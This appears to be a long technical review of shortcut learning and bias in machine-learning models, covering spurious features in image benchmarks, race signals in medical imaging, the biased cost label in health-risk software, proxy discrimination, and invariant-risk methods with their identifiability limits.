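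Learning from Failure reduced the drop from a mismatched background to 11.6 points but raised the drop from a mismatched object to 18.4. Li and colleagues traced this to the order in which networks learn shortcuts. After one pass through the data, the standard model's answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. A method that targets whatever the network learns first will find the background and miss the object, and one that is applied slightly later may do the opposite.

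Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, one of the most widely used image collections. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and models had learned to associate the watermark with cartons. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the test images, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Altering the textures in the training images, a common remedy for a different shortcut, made that network even more likely to label watermarked images as cartons.

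Their own remedy trains one final layer for each kind of altered image and combines the layers' predictions. On UrbanCars, it reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. It doesn't need a label for each image, but the developer must know which kinds of shortcut exist and how to alter them, so its success is good evidence that identifying shortcuts is valuable.

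Several shortcuts together can do less harm than one. *MiMu* (2025) reports that a model trained on images with both a background and a watermark shortcut did better than one trained on images with only the background shortcut, because it relied less on the background.

### Why the moles pop up

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a simplified linear model, in which the real signal and the shortcuts each count toward an answer with a certain strength. Suppose that in UrbanCars the vehicle's shape has strength 2, the background 1 and the object 2.5 (these numbers are invented). For a city car on a city street beside a cow, the total for the correct answer is 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the model gets it right. If the developer removes the influence of the background, which happened to favor the correct answer, the total falls to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the model gets it wrong.

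The worst case, a city car on a country road beside a cow, still improves, with the total rising from −1.5 to −0.5. In Alavi's model, worst-group accuracy (the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group) never falls as the developer removes more shortcuts, even though accuracy can fall for particular groups. The UrbanCars results fit this, since labeling one bias reduced the accuracy drop when both features were mismatched.

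The model also implies that a developer need not find every bias, as long as the real signal outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. For example, removing the object's influence leaves the shape with a weight of 2 and the background with a weight of 1, so predictions are correct in every group.

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts, each matching the label 95% of the time. The standard model scored 99.2% on images with the same mix of shortcuts as the training data and 0% on its worst group. Group DRO, which had group labels, reached only 34.4% on the worst group. Among 8,000 training images, one would expect none in which all four shortcuts are wrong, so Group DRO had no such examples to learn from.

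Alavi then used the same knowledge to edit the training images so that each shortcut varied at random and no longer predicted the label. Worst-group accuracy rose to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% that the network could reach from the animal alone. The explicit methods may therefore have failed on Biased MNIST, even with all seven biases known, partly because they sort images into groups and so need examples of rare combinations, which editing can create.

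But Alavi could make exact edits to these images because they had been put together from separate parts. On UrbanCars, exact edits raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%, while edits made by generative software raised it to only 72.0%. Across the tests, only 14% to 43% of the software's accepted edits changed the type of background. Edits that damage the real signal can also sharply lower accuracy. In an experiment with bird photographs, Alavi edited only the background, leaving a watermark shortcut in place. When 5% of the edits also swapped in the wrong bird, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

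### Labels for the wrong thing

Developers may have labels for a disadvantaged group but not for what causes the disadvantage. Alloula and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex than the other. Balancing the training data by sex didn't help. Later research found that images of men and women differed in how often they showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test data for drains and wires, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

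Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets of images and text. In their X-ray version, pacemakers are the spurious feature and predict the diagnosis more reliably for one sex than for the other. Grouping the data by the attribute that showed the disparity, such as sex, made overall performance worse than no mitigation in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping by the spurious feature and the diagnosis together worked much better, even for the disparity between the sexes. Accuracy for the worse-off group was 71% without mitigation. Averaged over group DRO and a resampling method, it was 69% when the data were grouped by the attribute that showed the disparity and 78% when they were grouped by the spurious feature and the diagnosis.

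This is the most direct support here for the view that developers correct the wrong thing. The researchers suggest that developers who don't know whether the available labels relate to the bias should not attempt mitigation, because mitigation using random groups usually did harm too.

Finer groups did not hurt performance in these experiments, and the finest grouping, with eight groups, gave the worse-off group its best accuracy, 79%. This is compatible with the collapse on Biased MNIST, where there were millions of groups, because splitting the data further is safe only while each group still has enough examples.

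### Doing without group labels

Since 2025, researchers have proposed many more methods that train without group labels, but most still use them to choose settings or the final model. *NeuronTune* (2025) classes methods that infer the groups as "semi-supervised" because they need some group labels in a held-out set for the best results. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists Learning from Failure among the methods that need group labels in validation, and its comparison uses worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every method. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) compares methods that need few or no group labels for training, but tunes them on a small validation sample with group labels.

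These labels can determine whether mitigation works. Alloula and colleagues tested Just Train Twice, which trains a standard model briefly and then gives extra weight to the cases it got wrong. Its success depended on which groups they used to select the final model. Even with the labels, the validation data may contain too few minority cases to choose settings reliably. Delzer and Bender (2026) found this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, where they kept the bias in their validation data, as would happen in practice.

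Some recent methods avoid bias labels altogether. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) uses none in training or validation, and reports worst-group accuracy comparable to or better than group DRO's on four benchmarks. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare how several different networks represent the same data, and report consistent gains on seven benchmarks. They also argue for avoiding bias labels because the attributes people annotate may not be the shortcuts a model actually uses.

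The results are still uneven. Alavi tested ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method whose validation data need only the correct answers. On UrbanCars, it raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 88.5%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO. On one version of Spawrious, a benchmark with misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy stayed at the standard model's 55.1%, while group DRO reached 80.1%. Alavi could measure this difference only because both benchmarks list their biases. A developer without such a list could run ShortcutProbe on new data but could not measure worst-group accuracy to check whether it had worked.

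## Why does deleting the protected attribute leave the bias in place?

The simplest remedy for a biased model is to delete the protected attribute from its inputs, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness". This tends to fail because other inputs can reflect the same bias (Kusner and Loftus, 2020, *The long road to fairer algorithms*). A model that advises judges on parole might receive no data on ethnic origin but still receive each prisoner's number of previous offences, which partly reflects past racial bias in policing. Most data reflect bias in similar ways, so developers have to either keep biased data or delete nearly everything.

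A model learns to use whatever features help predict the label. If the label differs between groups, any feature that reveals a person's group will help. Deleting the group column removes only the most obvious of these features, and others can take its place. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity even from vital signs alone. The name of a college can also act as a racial cue for a language model.

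### Many weak clues

Suppose that a lender's customers come from two groups of equal size, and that it records fifteen yes/no features, each of which matches a person's group 60% of the time. For example, 60% of group B and 40% of group A might rent their homes. Any one of these features is a poor guide to someone's group, since it is wrong for two people in five. But a majority vote of all fifteen is right whenever at least eight of them are right. If the features are independent within each group, the probability of that is

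Σ (k = 8 to 15) C(15, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(15−k) ≈ 0.79,

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from fifteen. With 101 such features, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average 60.6 of the 101 point to the correct group, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so a wrong majority requires a shortfall of roughly two standard deviations.

Deleting any single feature would still leave the attribute predictable. Removing two of the fifteen features lowers the accuracy of the vote only from 79% to 77%, and removing 50 of the 101 still leaves it at about 93%. Each deletion may also discard information the lender legitimately needs. A developer who checked the features one at a time would see only many weak correlations. It is more informative to test how well all the features together predict the attribute, as Simson and colleagues did for their datasets.

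Real features are rarely independent. Postcode, rent and income partly repeat the same information, so fifteen features like these would do worse than 79%, and fifteen copies of one feature would do no better than 60%. But a trained model can give more weight to the informative features and use combinations that a simple vote would miss.

### Race in medical images

A medical image has no race column to delete, and thousands of pixels can each carry a little information about race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and scans, a task radiologists widely believed to be almost impossible. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5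 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.95 doesn't mean the network classifies 95% of patients correctly.

For Black patients, the networks reached 0.94 to 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another still reached 0.96 to 0.98, so the quirks of a single hospital can't fully explain the results. The

 networks reached 0.92 on neck X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

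Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations, either by trying to predict race from a suspected cue alone or by removing the cue from the images.

| Suspected cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | up to 0.61 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age alone | 0.61 |
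| Several at once | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64–0.65 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94–0.96 |
| Important regions | Cover the areas that mattered most to the network | at least 0.67 |
| Fine detail | Blur the image | 0.64–0.72 |

The signal remained even when the images were severely degraded. AUC was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels and still better than chance at 4 by 4. In most cases, one ninth of an image was almost as useful as the whole. One filter removed so much detail that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell the images were X-rays, yet the network still performed well.

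The researchers could not isolate the image features responsible and concluded that making such models "colorblind" might be impossible. They recommended that datasets record patients' race where possible, so developers can check how models perform for each group.

The evidence that none of the suspected cues matters much has two weaknesses. A network trained on data with equal disease distributions reached only 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the test with diagnoses alone suggests, although balancing the data may also have left fewer images for training. The researchers also acknowledge that clipping bright pixels may not remove all traces of bone.

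### What carries the signal?

Later work has found several cues, which differ between types of image. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes chest X-rays altered to show which changes affect a classifier's answer. The ribs, shoulder blades and other bones became more or less conspicuous in these images, which the paper interprets as a sign that bone density predicts race. This seems to conflict with the clipping test, but both results could be right if bone density is one of many cues, because the network could then predict race without it.

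In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built software that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. When they compared images of white and Asian patients, it mostly picked out differences in medical practice rather than anatomy, such as the position of an implanted catheter's tip. They infer that racial prediction depends largely on non-biological factors. The evidence is only suggestive, because their race classifier was about 75% accurate, they used only the images it classified most confidently, and the software ranked the right description first in just 47% of test cases with known answers.

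In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traced most of the racial signal to areas outside the heart, including fat under the skin and image artefacts. Cropping tightly around the heart made race harder to predict. This would probably help less with brain scans, where Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, found that the demographic signal comes mainly from anatomy and less from how the scanner produced the image. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race much less accurately, and that their predictions apparently relied on characteristics known to differ between racial groups in large populations.

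### Does a diagnostic model use race?

A network that can learn to predict race doesn't necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability", though they did not measure any new disparities in diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) are more cautious in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. They cite earlier research in which diagnostic networks held about as much racial information as a network trained on ImageNet, a general image collection. This suggests that training on diagnosis led the networks to rely on race only slightly, if at all.

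Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, froze it, and then trained a small classifier to predict race from its internal representation. The classifier's AUC was 0.64, far below what Gichoya and colleagues achieved by training whole networks to recognize race. The two experiments used different test data, but the gap in AUC is large enough to suggest that a diagnostic network retains much less racial information than the image contains.

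Cropping the images to the lungs reduced that information further, but only on X-rays from a second hospital. There, the AUC for race fell from 0.62 to 0.59 and the average racial gap in diagnostic AUC fell from 0.078 to 0.068, with almost no loss of diagnostic performance. On X-rays from the original hospital, the race AUC barely changed and the gap rose slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035. These improvements are small, although Sutariya and Petersen call cropping an effective strategy.

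There is also evidence that diagnostic models use race. Everyday AI republished an MIT report on research in which the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest fairness gaps. This fits with the models using demographic shortcuts, but something else about them could explain both findings.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) provides the closest test of deletion. It compared chest X-ray models whose image networks had first learned from radiology reports that either named the patient's race, sex and age band or contained no demographic terms. Leaving out the terms made little difference to the median racial gap in false positive rates within hospitals, which was 10.2 percentage points with them and 9.2 without them.

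Across all 299 models in the study, AUC for diagnosis did not differ significantly by race in either hospital, meaning the models ranked sick patients above healthy ones about equally well in each group. This suggests that the gap in false positives arose because everyone had the same cutoff. If so, adjusting the cutoff for each group could reduce the gap even if nobody finds out which pixels reveal race.

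### When the label is biased

Sometimes the main problem is the label, which can be wrong even when every feature is accurate. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented a case of this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. US health systems use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for programs that offer extra nursing and appointments. The researchers used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to study a widely used product that did not take race as an input.

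The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

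The software was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care in the coming year, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that the reasons include barriers to access, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Even accurate cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' needs relative to white patients'. Checking the software only against costs would have revealed little wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs.

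To measure the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, without race, but had each predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label | Black share of patients selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
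| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for more of the illness but less of the total spending, which matters if the program is meant to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Only the label changed, so the repair needed no fairness penalty or separate cutoffs.

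This is strong evidence that finding the cause of a bias can make it much easier to fix. The hospital already had records of patients' illnesses, whereas in the credit scoring that Blattner and Nelson studied, the missing information wasn't in the files at all. The researchers could also see the software's inputs, predictions and label, which manufacturers rarely disclose.

Training the model on chronic conditions only partly fixed the bias. The group it selected was 26.7% Black, compared with 46.5% in the simulation, which used patients' actual illnesses rather than predictions. Doctors also corrected little of the original bias when they reviewed patients for the program. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, and choosing at random among people with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black.

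Software may help to compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied the method AEquity to the same problem and reported that the method could identify the least biased of the three labels using the records of 1,024 patients. But someone first had to think of the alternative labels and collect them.

### What developers want to know

Nine of the eleven practitioners interviewed for *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases* wanted this kind of diagnosis for their own models. One expected a tool for tracing causes to show which data to rebalance. Two wanted it partly for communication, such as explaining to colleagues why a model did badly on some customers. Another said a bias is easy to solve once you know about it, but "typically, we just don't know."

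All eleven worked for one large technology company, five of them on personalized advertising. Seven described models that performed worse for some customers, where discrimination was not at issue. Their confidence that known biases are easy to fix may come from working on these milder problems. That confidence fits the health-cost case better than it fits the credit scores or the experiments in which explicit methods failed even with every bias labeled.

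Five of them also had trouble finding out which group people belonged to. One had tried two suppliers of demographic data and found that much of it was wrong. A company that never collects the protected attribute, or deletes it from its records as well as from the model's inputs, may be unable to measure the bias that remains.

### Proxy or legitimate reason?

Even if a tool found the features responsible for a gap, someone would still have to decide whether the model may use them, because a feature can be both a proxy for the protected attribute and a legitimate basis for a decision. Income is correlated with race in the United States, but it also affects whether a borrower can afford the payments. Bone density in an X-ray may indicate race, but a model needs it to detect osteoporosis.

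The same correlations can also have different causes. Kusner and Loftus point out that employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for them to repay loans. A table of incomes, disabilities and defaults might look the same if disabled people's lower incomes had some other cause. The lender's risk is the same in both cases, but for many people, whether it is fair to use income would depend on the cause.

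Akash and colleagues used a simple test that changes only the protected attributes in a person's record. This test can't detect proxies, because a model that doesn't receive those attributes passes automatically, however many proxies it uses.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use an example from the German Credit data, where none of the car loan applicants were single women. A rule that approves single people who want a car and a rule that approves single men who want a car therefore make the same decision about every applicant in the data, but a test that only checks whether a rule mentions gender would flag only the second. For this reason, Sonna and Grastien call a decision biased if every sufficient explanation for it either mentions the protected attribute or, among the people in the data, applies only to those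 who share the same value of it.

This definition catches features that act as proxies in combination, such as being single and wanting a car, neither of which identifies men by itself. But the result depends on which people count as real. The 1,000 old records might lack single women who want cars only by chance, and one new applicant could change the result.

The definition also doesn't settle which proxies are legitimate. To address this, Sonna and Grastien introduce "aptitude", a quality that matters to the decision and doesn't depend on group membership, such as reliability in repaying debts. Reliable men and reliable women may have different records, and a fair system would treat those records as equivalent. But someone still has to decide what the aptitude is and which records show it, which requires the moral judgement that the formal definition seemed to avoid.

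### Causal and legal tests

Causal accounts of discrimination concern how the protected attribute affects the decision. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and Loftus describe, requires that a person would have received the same decision if the attribute had been different. Unlike the simple test, which changes only the attribute, it also changes whatever the attribute affects. For example, if being a woman lowered someone's salary, the test compares the decision she received with the one she would have received as a man with a higher salary.

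Applied strictly, this standard would rule out many useful features. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus et al., 2018) therefore considers approaches that permit some causal paths and forbid others. For example, gender may influence which subject a student chooses, and the subject may influence whether a university admits them. A university could accept that path and still forbid any direct effect of gender on admission. People have to choose which paths to allow, since the causal model only describes them.

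US employment law, as Barocas and Selbst describe it, forbids disparate treatment, which includes deliberately using a proxy to exclude a group. It also restricts disparate impact, where a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage, but the employer can defend the rule as a business necessity. Barocas and Selbst worried that employers could too easily use this defense for machine learning, which is designed to find features that predict the outcome an employer cares about.

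The four-fifths rule is a common screening test for disparate impact. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes it as flagging a model when the ratio between two groups' rates of favorable predictions falls outside about 0.80 to 1.25. In the loan table at the start, the lender approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.625, so the rule would flag the model without identifying any proxy. Some other areas of law restrict particular features. In the practitioner interviews, one data scientist said that a bank may not use people's location to decide whether to show them a mortgage.

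The causal and legal approaches can give opposite results. Kusner and Loftus give an example in which a person's country of origin influences both their religion and their chance of a visa. A model that used only country of origin would satisfy counterfactual fairness for religion, because changing a person's religion doesn't change where they come from. But a comparison of approval rates might show that it rejects most applicants of one religion. Conversely, a model could wrongly reject ten women and wrongly accept ten other women, all because of their gender. The approval rates would look equal, but all twenty decisions would fail the counterfactual test.

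Causal accounts and the business-necessity defense also differ on what justifies using a feature. On a causal account, a short credit history can be objectionable if discrimination made it short. The business-necessity defense may still permit a feature with an unjust origin if it predicts well enough to serve the decision maker's legitimate purpose and no less harmful alternative would serve that purpose.

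Causal accounts are also hard to apply in practice, because different causal models can fit the same data. Kusner and Loftus recommend combining expert knowledge with experiments, such as showing doctors two patient profiles that differ only in the patient's name, with each name associated with a different ethnic group. If the doctors recommend the same treatment for both, the name is not a source of bias. But few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so experiments like this can underestimate discrimination.

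## Can biasing features be identified from the data alone?

Spurious features are also hard to find because different causal models can fit the same data. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan et al., 2022) proved that a dataset of inputs and labels does not determine which inputs are spurious. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, because a feature that will keep predicting the label and one that will soon stop can show exactly the same pattern in the data.

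Under one definition, a feature is stable if it directly causes the label. The probability of the label given its direct causes stays the same across all environments, such as different hospitals, countries or years. The probability of the label given a spurious feature can change between environments.

Formally, let V be the stable features, S the spurious ones and Y the label. The joint distribution P(V, S, Y) gives the probability of every combination of values, which is all that even an unlimited dataset could reveal. According to the theorem, whatever process produced this distribution, a different process could have produced the same one with different stable features, including at least one that was originally spurious. When there is one stable feature, the core of the proof is that anyone can write a joint probability in two orders:

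P(V) × P(Y | V) × P(S | V, Y) = P(S) × P(Y | S) × P(V | S, Y).

The left side fits a world in which V comes first and helps determine the label, and the right side fits one in which S does. The two sides are always equal, so we can't tell from the data which world produced them.

### Two explanations for the same numbers

In Lin and colleagues' example, each image shows a red or green handwritten digit and has one of two labels. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of images and its color in 85%. Half the images came from one source and half from another, but nobody recorded which came from where.

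Shape may be the stable feature. If so, it determines the label with 75% reliability in both sources, while color merely accompanies the label, in 80% of images from source 1 and 90% from source 2. Alternatively, color may be the stable feature and determine the label with 85% reliability in both sources, while shape merely accompanies it, in 80% of images from source 1 and 70% from source 2. The table gives the probability of each combination.

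| | Shape stable: source 1 | Shape stable: source 2 | Shape stable: mixed | Color stable: source 1 | Color stable: source 2 | Color stable: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the label | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.6375 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Only shape matches | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Only color matches | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.2125 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither matches | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

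Shape and color are wrong independently of each other, so the figures for the mixed images are products: 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 and 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. These figures are the same whichever feature is stable, so an algorithm that receives only the mixed images has no basis for choosing between the two explanations.

Separating the sources resolves the ambiguity. The first two rows add up to the share of images in which shape matches the label. That share is 0.75 in both sources if shape is stable, but 0.80 in one and 0.70 in the other if color is stable.

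Hardt and colleagues had already described a similar ambiguity in fairness. They imagined two lenders. The first lender's best score combines applicants' financial activity with something that merely reveals their group, such as the languages they speak at home. This looks like profiling. The second lender's best score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between groups but is the only thing that affects repayment. With suitably chosen probabilities, group, repayment and score have the same joint distribution for both lenders, so any test that uses only these three gives the same result for both. Having the features as well doesn't help unless somebody knows what they mean, because the wealth figure in this construction equals the sum of the first lender's two features.

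### When the environments are known

Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned the comparison between sources into a training method. Their example is a network that learns to tell cows from camels by the landscape, because most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country are on grass and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows varies, but the cows themselves look the same in both. Developers usually destroy this information by pooling and shuffling their data. The people who prepared MNIST, for example, deliberately mixed the digits of different writers.

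The practical version of the method looks for a model Φ that minimizes

Σ over environments e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × D_e(Φ)² ].

R_e is the model's average error in environment e. D_e is the rate at which that error would change if someone scaled all the model's outputs up or down, making its predictions more or less confident. D_e is zero when the level of confidence suits that environment. In the digit example where shape is the stable feature, a model that relies on color should be 80% confident in source 1 and 90% in source 2, so no single level suits both. A model that relies on shape should be 75% confident in both, so it can avoid the penalty.

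Some spurious features are consequences of the label. For example, calls from debt collectors predict default very well, but only because default causes them. Arjovsky and colleagues analyze a linear case in which one feature causes the outcome and another results from it. A model with both features gives the consequence a weight of about 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other, while a model with only the cause gives it a weight of 1 in both. Minimizing the worst environment's error, as group DRO would do with environments as its groups, doesn't solve this because it amounts to reweighting the environments, and any mixture of these two gives the consequence the larger weight.

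Knowing the environments is not always enough to identify the stable features. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives conditions under which it is enough. The relationship between the selected features and the outcome must vary between environments whenever a stable feature is left out or a spurious one is added, and spurious features must never exactly compensate for a missing stable one.

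Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski found stricter limits on the training method itself in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their linear model, the method recovers the stable features if there are more environments than dimensions of spurious variation. With fewer, it relies on spurious features, and a model that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the correct one. In the nonlinear case, a model can meet the method's objective almost perfectly and still behave like a standard model in a sufficiently different environment. If the spurious correlations reverse there, its accuracy falls almost to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two environments were often enough in practice, but a photograph's background can vary in far more ways than there are environments to train on.

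Comparing environments also can't expose a bias that is the same everywhere. The health-care software described earlier underestimated Black patients' needs because less money was spent on their care. If that spending gap were the same at every hospital, the link between illness and cost would look stable.

### Guessing the environments

Most datasets don't record environments, so researchers have tried to infer them. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, train a standard model, then divide the training data into two environments so that the relationship between the model's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible. If the model relies on color, images whose color matches the label go into one environment and the rest into the other. Color then predicts the label in one environment and the opposite label in the other, so invariant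 risk minimization will discard it.

This depends on the standard model having learned the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues built both versions of their digit example to test what happens when it hasn't. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. They also tried *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), the implicit method that gives extra weight to cases a deliberately biased network gets wrong. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

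| | Shape stable | Color stable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Environment inference | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimization with the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

A model that used only the stable feature could reach about 75% in one version and 85% in the other. The methods without environment labels apparently behaved the same way in both, as expected from the theorem. The standard model and Learning from Failure relied mainly on color, while environment inference discarded color and kept shape. Each therefore did well on one version and badly on the other.

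Creager and colleagues had found this weakness themselves. In the usual version of the dataset, 25% of the labels disagree with the digit's shape, so color is the better predictor. When they reduced this share below 10%, shape became the better predictor and the standard model did well, but environment inference failed.

On more natural data, the assumption often holds. One benchmark contains photographs of land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. Environment inference raised accuracy for the worst group from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with real group labels. For detecting toxic online comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO, although the researchers used group labels to choose the settings for that task.

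*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for those labels. The researchers train two networks, each on a random half of the data. When a network confidently predicts a different label for an example from the other half, the training procedure often replaces the example's label with that prediction, so the networks reinforce each other's shortcuts. After training, every example that either network gets wrong goes into one environment and the rest go into the other. The researchers choose the settings that produce the most replaced labels.

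On four common benchmarks, group DRO reached an average worst-group accuracy of 80.4% with these environments, 80.6% with human labels and 67.3% with neither. This is strong evidence that implicit methods can work without bias labels. The result is consistent with the theorem because the method relies on shortcuts being easier and faster to learn than the real signal. The inferred environments don't suit every training method. On the toxic comments, a method that trains on equal-sized groups scored 71.1% for the worst group with human labels but 44.6% with the inferred environments.

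Learning from Failure depends on much the same assumption, as does *ProME* (2026), which calls it the "shortcut-first hypothesis" and puts examples that fit their labels poorly after initial training into a separate environment. All these methods can discard the real signal when it is the easiest thing to learn. Heterogeneous risk minimization, which Lin and colleagues also discuss, instead assumes that spurious features differ more than stable ones between clusters of the data. It can fail when the stable features differ more, for example if one cluster has mostly young patients and another mostly old ones, and age really does affect the disease.

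Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, proved a similar impossibility for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. To avoid this, they assume that every spurious feature's link with the label varies between environments, and that the stable feature is either always the stronger predictor or always the weaker one. They write that the assumption about strength resolves the counterexample by Lin and colleagues.

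The assumption doesn't seem to be enough on its own to identify the biasing feature. Shape could be the stable feature and the weaker predictor in both sources, at 75% against 80% and 90% for color. Or color could be the stable feature and the stronger predictor in both, at 85% against 80% and 70% for shape. Both cases satisfy the assumption and produce the same mixed data. The proposed method also needs a helper model that responds to whatever varies between environments, and the mixed data can't show whether a particular model does.

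### Dates, places and experiments

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) describes a circular problem. Developers need good environments to find out which correlations are spurious, but they must already know this to define good environments. Information from outside the inputs and labels can solve this problem.

Lin and colleagues propose using other information in the records, such as the date or place of collection. Their method uses this information to divide the data into the groups across which the model's predictions are least stable, then trains the model to be stable across those groups. They prove that the method finds the stable features under two main conditions. First, once the stable features are known, the extra information must reveal nothing more about the label. Second, for every spurious feature, some division of the data must change how that feature relates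 to the label.

The method was tested on photographs in which smiling was correlated with gender, without access to the gender labels. The standard model's worst test accuracy was 47.6%. The method did no better with one annotation other than gender, but it reached 67.3% with seven, including youth and eyeglasses. Invariant risk minimization with environments based on gender reached 75.0%.

In another experiment, the model learned to recognize types of land cover from satellite data outside Africa and was then tested in Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% for the standard model, 66.1% when the method used location and 62.5% when it used climate. Lin and colleagues explain that climate itself helps predict land cover, which violates the first condition. Environment inference, which used no side information, reached 64.8%, so a reasonable guess at the environments can work better than poorly chosen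 side information.

Splitting a dataset arbitrarily is not a reliable way to identify biasing features. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them does not help, and that splitting by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and make a stable feature look unstable.

An experiment can test more directly whether color causes the label, because changing the color will change the label only if it does. But a lender can't assign people credit histories to see whether they then default.

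Ordinary knowledge is often enough to identify a biasing feature. The theorem guarantees that an alternative explanation exists, but that explanation may not be believable. For example, the photographs of cows and camels are compatible with sand turning animals into camels, which we can reject without an experiment. In medicine, the answer may be less obvious. The position of a catheter in an X-ray could reflect the severity of a patient's illness or just the habits of one hospital, and a developer may have to ask a doctor which it is.

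### Identifiable but hard to find

Even if the environments determine the stable features, finding them may take too long. The obvious procedure is to try every subset of features and check which subsets predict the label the same way in every environment. With 40 features, there are more than a trillion subsets.

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proved that this problem is NP-hard. A fast algorithm that always solved it could also be used to solve many other problems quickly, including large logic puzzles, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. The problem is NP-hard even with only two environments and linear relationships, and even when the data are sufficient to determine the stable features. By contrast, finding the best linear predictor for the pooled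 data is computationally easy.

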